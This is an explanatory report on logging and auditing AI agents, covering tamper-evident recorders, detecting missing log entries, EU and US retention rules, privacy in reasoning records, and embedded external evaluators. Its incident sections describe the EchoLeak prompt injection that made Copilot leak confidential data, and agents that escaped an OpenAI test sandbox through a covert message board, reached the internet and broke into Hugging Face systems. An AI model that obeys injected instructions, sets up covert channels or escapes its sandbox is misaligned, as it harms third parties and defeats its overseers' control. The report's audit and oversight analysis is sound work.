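*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a recorder for agents. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy decision, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the chain of thought because it varies between providers, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

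The recorder chains the events, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, and links each tree's root to the previous root. It then publishes the linked roots, but not the events, on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly.

| | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
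| Publishing hashes for 100,000 events | None | $2.30 on a low-cost network, $6,885 on Ethereum's main network |

The 48 microseconds is the total time, about 28 more than plain logging, although the paper describes all of it as added time. Closing a batch takes around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the transaction. Both times are negligible next to a two-second refund call. The dollar figures are projected from measurements on a test network and assume particular network fees.

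Bindschaedler and colleagues also altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but, as expected, missed them at the last event. The chain and the Merkle trees together detected them at all ten. Only the published roots exposed a second, internally valid version of the log.

The design assumes that at least one of three things is true: the published hashes remain available and unchanged, the verifiers' keys and any outside monitoring stay secure, or a copy of the raw log exists on another machine. To read an event, a verifier also needs its content, which can't be recovered from a hash. After an attacker takes over the agent's machine, new entries may already be false when they are written. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

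### Whether a blockchain is worth using

Bindschaedler and colleagues' main argument for the blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute don't need to have chosen a witness in advance. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They didn't test any of these alternatives. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes a blockchain but acknowledges that other witnesses may offer similar properties under different trust assumptions.

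A blockchain adds little for most deployers. The shop can email a hash to its auditor every hour. A blockchain could help if the shop's agent dealt directly with another company's agent and the two companies had never agreed on a witness. They would still have to establish which blockchain account belongs to the recorder and who keeps the events. Publishing a daily hash in a newspaper doesn't require a prior agreement either, but it leaves entries open to undetected changes for longer than an hourly hash does.

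### Why a valid chain can lack entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because the records were already false when aider computed the hashes.

Zhao gives a short proof that stronger seals wouldn't reveal an action the agent never logged. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log, its signatures and the hashes that witnesses hold are identical in both, so nobody who has only these can tell whether every email had approval.

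Such gaps also occur by accident. The research harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for multiple calls or an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although each record looked complete.

The agent's closing report can't replace missing records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that these reports mentioned an average of only 9.4% of the agent's actions across 5,115 sessions.

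### Finding missing entries

Sequence numbers are the simplest check for missing records. If a log goes from call 57 to call 59, call 58 is missing. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, includes sequence numbers in its hash chain, so its verifier can distinguish a gap from an altered entry. However, the numbers have to be assigned at a point that every action passes through, because if the harness assigns them only as it writes entries, an action it doesn't log leaves no gap.

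In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated a counter that estimates the total number of actions with a 95% interval. The interval contained the true total in 94.4% of tests when the log lost entries independently of each other, in 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the counter, and in none when entries disappeared in blocks of twelve.

Comparing the log with an independent record is more reliable than checking the log alone. Dai and colleagues used boundary capture to record the harness's traffic with the model and the processes it started, and compared this record with the harness's own log. Entries missing from the log indicated omissions, while entries found only in the log indicated inventions or changes. With rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, and found genuine omissions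 by SWE-agent in 15 of them. In a separate test without the independent record, one model noticed 49% of alterations and panels of three people noticed 37%.

A checklist of required calls is much weaker. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted every call from 48 records, and a checklist flagged only 24. The other 24 runs had made only optional calls, which weren't on the list.

The best outside record often comes from the service that the agent called. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol in which the service signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. This takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing and 467 bytes per call. The agent's operator can't forge a receipt, but the log's operator could return only some of the receipts, and a service could collude with the agent's operator. According to Figuera, no services had adopted the protocol.

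Append-only storage protects entries once they arrive, but it can't help with entries that the harness never sends. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The harness should instead send each entry immediately to append-only storage that the agent can't access. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends locked storage for this purpose, along with a separate log of agents' requests to AWS services.

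### Estimating what every log missed

Sometimes no single system has a complete list. Suppose the shop's agent updates customers' addresses. The agent's logs contain 160 updates and the database shows 150, because later changes have overwritten some. Both contain 120 of them, so 40 are only in the logs and 30 only in the database. The estimated number missing from both is

40 × 30 ÷ 120 = 10

The database shows 120 of the 160 logged updates, or 75%. If the 30 unlogged updates it shows are also 75% of their total, there were 40 unlogged updates.

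Theodoro tested this method by repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded an agent's logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Without the record of the final state, it contained the true number in only 10 of them, because the same outages affected both remaining logs. The method also fails if the logs tend to lose the updates that the database doesn't show. In one simulation of this, only 18.7% of the intervals contained the true number, but they were barely wider than before, so the shop would have had no warning.

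### Checking the refund records

For refunds, the shop doesn't need an estimate, because the payment service has its own list. The checks would catch different faults:

| Fault | Hash chain with an outside witness | Comparison with the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes R-207 to R-118 in e5 | Detected if the witness already had the hash | Detected: no log entry mentions R-207 |
| The harness never logs c-7 or its result | Missed | Detected: R-207 has no matching call |
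| The harness logs a refund that it never sent | Missed | Detected: the call has no matching payment |
| The critique in e6 claims a check that never ran | Missed | Detected only if the service also logs lookups |
| The reasoning in e3 gives the wrong cause | Missed | Missed |

In the original example, the comparison shows no discrepancy even though the shop paid twice, because the payment records are complete. R-118 matches a call in run 41, and R-207 matches c-7.

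The comparison can also show whether the harness failed to log a lookup before e6, if it uses the service's access log. A list of payments wouldn't include the lookup, because a lookup moves no money.

### Who needs these checks

Auditors have the most need to detect missing and altered records, because they often have to convince someone who doesn't trust the shop. Zhao points out that refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One refund above $50 without approval disproves "a manager approves every refund above $50", provided the approval log is complete for that period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence of having seen every refund above $50. If the approval log for the hour of a refund is lost, the right finding is "undecidable", with a note of which record is missing.

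An attacker who reached the agent's machine may have edited its files, so incident responders should first secure the copies and hashes stored elsewhere. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), tool calls that are in an agent's log files but not in its transcript can suggest tampering. But an ordinary fault can also cause gaps, as SWE-agent's lost replies show.

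Developers usually trust their own logs and have less need for hashes, but a call missing from the log can mislead them about a fault. Researchers who used SWE-agent's records to count rejected tool calls would undercount them.

### Preserved reasoning can still be wrong

Suppose e3 passes every check. The model provider's copy shows that the model wrote "The shop still owes $80 on this order", and a witness's hash shows that nobody has changed it. The text may still be unfaithful. If the model left out what really led to the payment when it wrote the text, the hash chain is still valid, because it only detects later changes. Similarly, if the log holds only a summary, the chain can reveal changes to the summary but not what the summary omits.

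Readers can easily give an agent's own words too much weight. When Dai and colleagues asked models to label their own evidence, the models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share that rested on more than the agent's own words. Testing the cause still requires a rerun without note m-31.

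## What auditors need, how long logs are kept, and privacy

Even with a complete and unaltered log, an auditor needs to know which rule applied and what authority the deployer gave the agent. The auditor then compares both with the record of what the agent did.

An agent can break a policy while acting within its authority. The shop's policy requires a manager's approval for any refund above $50. Suppose an engineer had set the harness to let the agent pay up to $100 without asking anyone. The $80 refund in run 58 would then have been within the agent's authority but still against the policy, and the shop should correct the setting. If the harness limit was $50 and the payment went through anyway, the shop has to look for a bug. An auditor who compares only the payment with the policy can't tell these two cases apart.

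| | Rule | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The policy version, if the permission record includes it | The permission decision and any approval | The call and its result |
| Reasoning | Whether the model mentioned the rule | At most a claim that someone approved | The stated plan |
| Self-critique | The criterion the critic applied | Usually nothing | Which checks the agent says it made |
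| Memory | The rule text that the agent retrieved | Stored claims of permission, with their source | What the agent changed in its notes |

Much of the evidence about rules and authority is outside these logs, in the archive of old policies, the harness's settings and the system where managers approve refunds. If the model writes "the manager has approved this", the auditor should look for the approval in the refund approval system.

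Auditors also need evidence about the people who supervise the agent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It says an auditor would instead want the reviewer's name, what the reviewer could decide, what should trigger an intervention, how problems reach someone more senior, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

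### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Among these, National Law Review, a legal news site, lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The refund agent probably falls outside the definition. But suppose the shop also has an agent that ranks job applicants. That one would very likely be high-risk, and the following duties would apply:

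| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider of the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may present a risk |
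| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

One company can have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a company is a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, so a shop that builds its own hiring agent on another company's model would probably be both.

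The text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires logs to record events relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring of its product after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

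Six months is a minimum. Under both activemind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must also be appropriate to the system's intended purpose. If rejected applicants have a year to bring a discrimination claim, a company that deletes everything after six months could have trouble defending that period. But both articles allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

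None of these duties apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as the hiring agent, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028.

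### Whether the Act covers reasoning, critique and memory

Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention chains of thought, self-critiques or agent memory. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* concludes that the Act specifies the three purposes but no particular fields. A company therefore has to work out whether each kind of record is "relevant" to one of those purposes.

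The case is strongest for memory. Suppose the hiring agent stores the note "The manager prefers candidates without career breaks" and retrieves it for every later applicant. The note changes the ranking and may discriminate against parents. A provider that logs only the rankings could notice the effect but not easily find its source, so storing the note looks like an event relevant to identifying a risk. It may not count as a "substantial modification", because the Act's definition excludes changes the provider foresaw in its original assessment. A provider that gave its agent a memory presumably foresaw that the contents would change.

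It is harder to argue that the Act requires companies to log reasoning or self-critique, since they can often detect risks from outcomes. But if the harness stores this text automatically, a regulator could treat it as part of the logs the company must keep. That reading would give companies an incentive not to record their agents' reasoning, so that they would have none to keep or hand over.

The phrase "under their control" excludes raw reasoning that exists only on the model provider's servers. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the encrypted blocks in the shop's own log, because the shop controls the file but can't read those blocks.

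*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) reads Article 12 more broadly. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough to comply when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers or oversight that nobody exercised. The argument about causes is convincing. In the hiring example, a log of the agent's calls wouldn't show whether the recruiter read the ranking critically or just clicked "accept". It is less clear whether the law requires such records, because Article 12 lists specific items to log only for biometric identification and otherwise requires logging events relevant to its stated purposes.

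### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion

International technical standards such as ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging for AI systems, could settle some of these questions. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the standard as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. A company therefore has to identify its risks before it chooses which events to log.

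Voting on the draft standard *ISO/IEC DIS 24970* closed on 11 February 2026, according to its entry at Serbia's standards institute (ISS). By June it had become a final draft, the last stage before publication. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still at the stage where national bodies comment on a draft. Neither standard was final at that point (Smith 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

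The European draft matters more for compliance because it is meant to become a harmonised standard. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft covers how to implement logging, how to choose which events to log based on risk, which events deployers need for monitoring, and what information about logs to include in the instructions for use. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970.

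Companies may have less than six months to adapt before the first deadline, because iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. Planned dates for standards often change, so a company choosing a log format now should work from the three purposes in Article 12 and expect to rename some fields later.

### Rules in the United States

In the United States, the rules that apply to agent logs mostly cover a particular sector or type of decision, and they don't mention agents. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The shop would therefore have to keep its hiring agent's data much longer in California than the EU minimum. The agent's scores for each applicant clearly fall under the rule, but it is less certain whether its chain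 of thought does.

Federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) require hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, including when an agent opens a patient's file. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires securities firms to keep business communications for at least three years, which would presumably include an email that an agent sends to a client. These rules cover access, messages and decisions, so a company can comply without keeping any of an agent's reasoning.

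### What model providers keep

Some of the text an auditor may want is on the model provider's servers, where it usually doesn't stay long. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted business customers' API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Google kept prompts and outputs from paid use of its Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse. Anthropic could keep text for up to two years if its systems had flagged it as violating the usage policy, while some customers had contracts under which the provider kept almost nothing. These periods vary by product and change often, so the shop should check its own contract.

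Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store the input or output of a request after processing it, apart from exceptions such as a legal obligation. This leaves one fewer copy that a hacker or a court could obtain, but the provider can no longer confirm what the model wrote. If someone later disputes entry e3, the shop's log is the only record of it, so there is more reason to store that log where nobody can alter it unnoticed. Features that depend on storage, such as a session log on the provider's servers, conflict with zero retention.

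The encrypted blocks of reasoning could be an exception. A shop that stores them may have the last copy of the raw reasoning, but it could read that copy only if the provider agreed to decrypt it and still had the right key. A company that might want access should negotiate it in the contract, because it will have little leverage during an investigation.

### Personal data in reasoning records

Reasoning records can contain more about a customer than the reply does. Suppose a customer asking for a refund mentions that she has just come out of hospital. The agent's reply is about the refund, but its reasoning might read, "She is recovering from surgery, so I should keep this simple." The shop would then have health information in a log that its engineers use to look for slow tools.

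*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied privacy in reasoning models acting as personal agents. The models' reasoning often contained sensitive data about the user, even when the task gave no reason to share it. Outsiders could extract some of this text by planting instructions, and the models accidentally included some of it in their final answers. Making the models reason for longer made their answers more cautious, but their reasoning revealed more personal data. A deployer who checks only the replies could therefore conclude that a new model is safer even though its logs are more sensitive.

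The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to these records whether or not the agent is high-risk. It limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and allows a company to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The possibility of an audit some day is a weak purpose. A company has a much better one if, for example, it keeps refund transcripts for 90 days because most complaints do arrive in that time.

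People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company can keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the shop to keep the hiring agent's logs for at least six months, a minimum that datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, describes as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If an applicant then requests erasure after two months, the shop could keep the logs that the Act requires, but it would need another justification to keep an extra file of the agent's impressions of the applicant. For the refund agent's logs, the shop can't rely on the AI Act, only on the exception for legal claims while the second payment is in dispute.

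### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's retention policy. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. Until then, OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days.

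The order applied to consumer accounts and to ordinary business use of the API. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. It stored the data separately and said only a small legal and security team could access it.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. Copies of some chats that users had deleted therefore still existed months later because of a lawsuit that didn't involve those users. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

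The case shows that a deletion period is only a default, which an order can suspend, so deployers can't guarantee it to customers. Auditors can expect such orders to stop further deletion, but not to restore what a company has already erased or never stored.

### Four ways to limit exposure

A company that needs logs for audits has several ways to reduce the privacy risk, and each costs the auditor something different.

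| Measure | What it does for privacy | What an auditor may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes names, card numbers and other details from the stored text | Details that turn out to matter |
| Separate storage | Keeps customers' text away from the traces that engineers use daily | Time, and the link between the two if an identifier is missing |
| Short default retention, with extension after an incident | Limits how much data exists at any moment | Runs that nobody suspected in time |
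| Access by role | Limits who can read the text | Little, if the auditor's role includes access |

If a shop blacks out every customer's name in its agent logs, an auditor can't tell whether two refunds went to the same person. Replacing each name with a fixed code, such as "customer 17", keeps that pattern visible. The codes remain personal data under the GDPR as long as the shop can reverse them, but a stolen log reveals much less. Automatic redaction also misses some personal details. A program that finds 99% of them would leave 1,000 behind in a log with 100,000, and it will probably do worst on free text such as reasoning.

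A short retention period that can be extended works only if someone notices the problem before the relevant logs are deleted. Suppose the shop deletes transcripts after 30 days and the customer's bank asks about the second payment on 5 April. The shop can still save the transcript of run 58, from 9 March, but it deleted the transcript of run 41, from 3 March, on 2 April. It would know that the agent had relied on a stale note, but would no longer have the record showing why the note was stale.

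The shop could reduce this problem by keeping different fields for different lengths of time. It could keep call identifiers, amounts, permission decisions and payment numbers, which contain little personal text, for a year or more. It could delete messages and reasoning after 30 or 90 days, unless a complaint, a failed check or a duplicate payment triggers an extension. The extension should cover the run in the complaint and every other run that touched the same order or memory note.

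Role-based access and separate storage work well together, but neither reduces how much data the shop holds, so they don't protect it from a court order. The system should also log each time someone opens the restricted text, since auditors and responders can misuse their access too.

### What outside evaluators can see

The companies that develop the models hold the most sensitive agent records, and until recently almost no outsider could read them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it uses the model, and an outsider can't learn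 about those from the model alone.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with internal tools and about the same level of access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in each category.

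OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, and their access differs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce will have access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, and to many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI declined.

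Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo asks, among other things, whether a reader could detect reasoning about subverting the developer's controls. Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

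METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards the model for successful behaviour. METR will be able to read transcripts and monitoring records from that run and test saved copies of the model. Goodfire studies the model's internal activations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say OpenAI promised more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in September of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal chat, and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships,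 and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The lack of access to internal chat limits an auditor, because a transcript can show that an agent bypassed a control, but employees' messages may be the only record of whether anyone knew.

Even when auditors have broad access, the public may see little of the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

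The terms allowed METR to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on conclusions when readers can't see the evidence. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator's verdict is partly a judgment, and other researchers can't examine that judgment without seeing the evidence behind it. People can rely on a financial auditor's opinion of confidential books because the profession largely agrees on how to check them. METR's notes on its redactions help because readers at least know which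 conclusions they have to take on trust.

### Whether outsiders should get the raw reasoning

Raw reasoning is the most disputed of these records. The main argument for access is that nobody can verify a summary without the original. For the same reason, auditors can't use summaries to answer Apollo's question about detecting subversion. Access is also feasible. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for an assessment in early 2026.

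The companies' strongest counterargument is that a competitor can train its own model on another model's reasoning and so copy abilities that were expensive to develop. OpenAI named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. It also said it didn't want to train the reasoning to suit users' preferences, or to show users reasoning that hadn't been trained that way. Auditors also have some reason to accept this second argument, because such training can make the reasoning less informative. Privacy is another objection, because raw text is likely to repeat more of what users wrote than a summary does.

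These objections apply much more strongly to releasing the text to every customer than to showing it to a few people who work on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality. A METR employee who reads a transcript at Anthropic can't easily train a rival model on it. Privacy still matters, but the company can choose transcripts from tests, which needn't contain real customers' data, and redact any others.

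These arrangements do not help the shop's own auditor, who wants to know about run 58 but does not work at the model provider. After an incident, the provider could decrypt the reasoning for a few named runs and show it to an auditor whom both companies accept. It could instead search the raw text itself and report the result, which would protect more of its secrets but be less convincing if its own model may be at fault. A deployer that accepts neither option can run an open-weight model and keep the raw text itself, but must then protect it.

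How much the shop's auditor loses without the raw text depends on the claim. To find out whether a manager approved the $80 refund, the auditor has to check the approval system, because a chain of thought can't prove it. But if the auditor suspects that the agent deliberately split a refund to avoid the limit, the raw text could be the best evidence available.

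## Reconstructing an incident from logs

When an agent has caused harm, the records of its run usually fit more than one explanation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to list the possible causes and to see which records would help to choose between them. They adapt it from aviation, where investigators work back from a pilot's error to the conditions and company practices behind it. Their framework has three groups of causes:

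- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and its harness.
- Contextual factors come from the particular run, including the task, the tools and the information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes flaws in observable behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

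The second refund had a cause in each group. The harness relied on the model to update its notes, so a crash could leave a note wrong (system). Note m-31 was out of date on 9 March (contextual). The agent paid the refund without looking up the order (cognitive). Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented the payment.

Ezell and colleagues also set out which records help to identify which causes. In shortened form:

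| Record | System | Contextual | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Yes | | |
| Logs of the harness's components | Yes | | |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | | |
| User's request, web pages and other outside text | | Yes | |
| Tool's version, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |
| Model's reasoning, replies and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
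| Settings and access to the model, mainly for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An empty cell doesn't always mean that a record is irrelevant. For example, to show that an agent misread a request, which is a cognitive error, an investigator needs the request as well as the reasoning. The list also has no separate row for self-critique or the agent's memory, although a memory record explained the second refund.

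### EchoLeak: what public information leaves open

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Copilot's harness didn't filter out the malicious email or stop the harmful output, but its design isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which safeguard failed or whether there was one. The attacker's text came through an inbox that Copilot could read, but little is public about which wordings worked.

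The cognitive error is the least certain part. Copilot's model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. Clearer labels on outside text would address the first problem, while the second would require different training or a control that blocks the transfer regardless of the model's output.

To choose between them, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its output. The reasoning might not settle the matter, since it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its output. Rerunning the old version with the email clearly marked as untrusted would be a useful second test. To judge Microsoft's repair, the investigator would also need the change log, because a filter that recognises one email may miss a reworded one.

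### The Hugging Face incident: warnings and detection

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face both had extensive logs of the same incident. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, then reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

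OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
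| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy agent activity, and an alert followed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked credentials |
| 7–13 July | Tests resumed, and agents reached the internet by another route and then broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect this at the time |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

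The June responders had already identified the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see its significance. The correct finding in the incident file did little good because it did not lead anyone to stop the run and did not reach the people who could have connected it to the later signs.

The alert on 19 July came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, again not from the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Hugging Face had found that intrusion independently. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped to detect it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

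The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. A shared credential alone would have been weaker evidence, since two unrelated attackers can find the same leaked password. The three matches together made a coincidence very unlikely, and the companies could see this without interpreting the agents' reasoning.

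OpenAI had the reasoning available for the reconstruction, but the text had triggered no alarm because OpenAI wasn't monitoring chains of thought where the incident took place. Its monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads such as ExploitGym.

### What the outside investigators received

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their data and methods in unusual detail. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

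The first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had supplied about 285, which it found mostly by searching for signs of the known steps of the intrusion. To test the selection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find who had written each. Of the 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only 3 to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

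OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address and found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. The new search was simpler and worked better because nobody had to know in advance what the attack looked like.

With the full set, the investigators traced 100 random messages again. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that wrote the message. For 6 more, they found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset had erased part of it. They found no author for the remaining message. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

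Both conclusions are plausible, but a sample of 100 leaves some room for error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to nearly 100% for 99 authors found out of 100, and from about 86% to 97% for 93 actions out of 100. The test also measures only activity on this board, so an agent that never used it would be missing from the transcripts without lowering the score.

### Rebuilding the times

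The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct the action times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them.

Agents sometimes learn the real time during a run, for instance by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web response with a fresh timestamp. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the entries between them evenly:

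estimated time = t₁ + (k ÷ n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the position of the entry. Suppose an agent sees the clock at 14:00 and again 60 steps later, at 14:30. The estimated time for step 20 is 14:10. This assumes that every step takes equally long, so if an early step was a 25-minute download, the true time of step 20 would be closer to 14:27.

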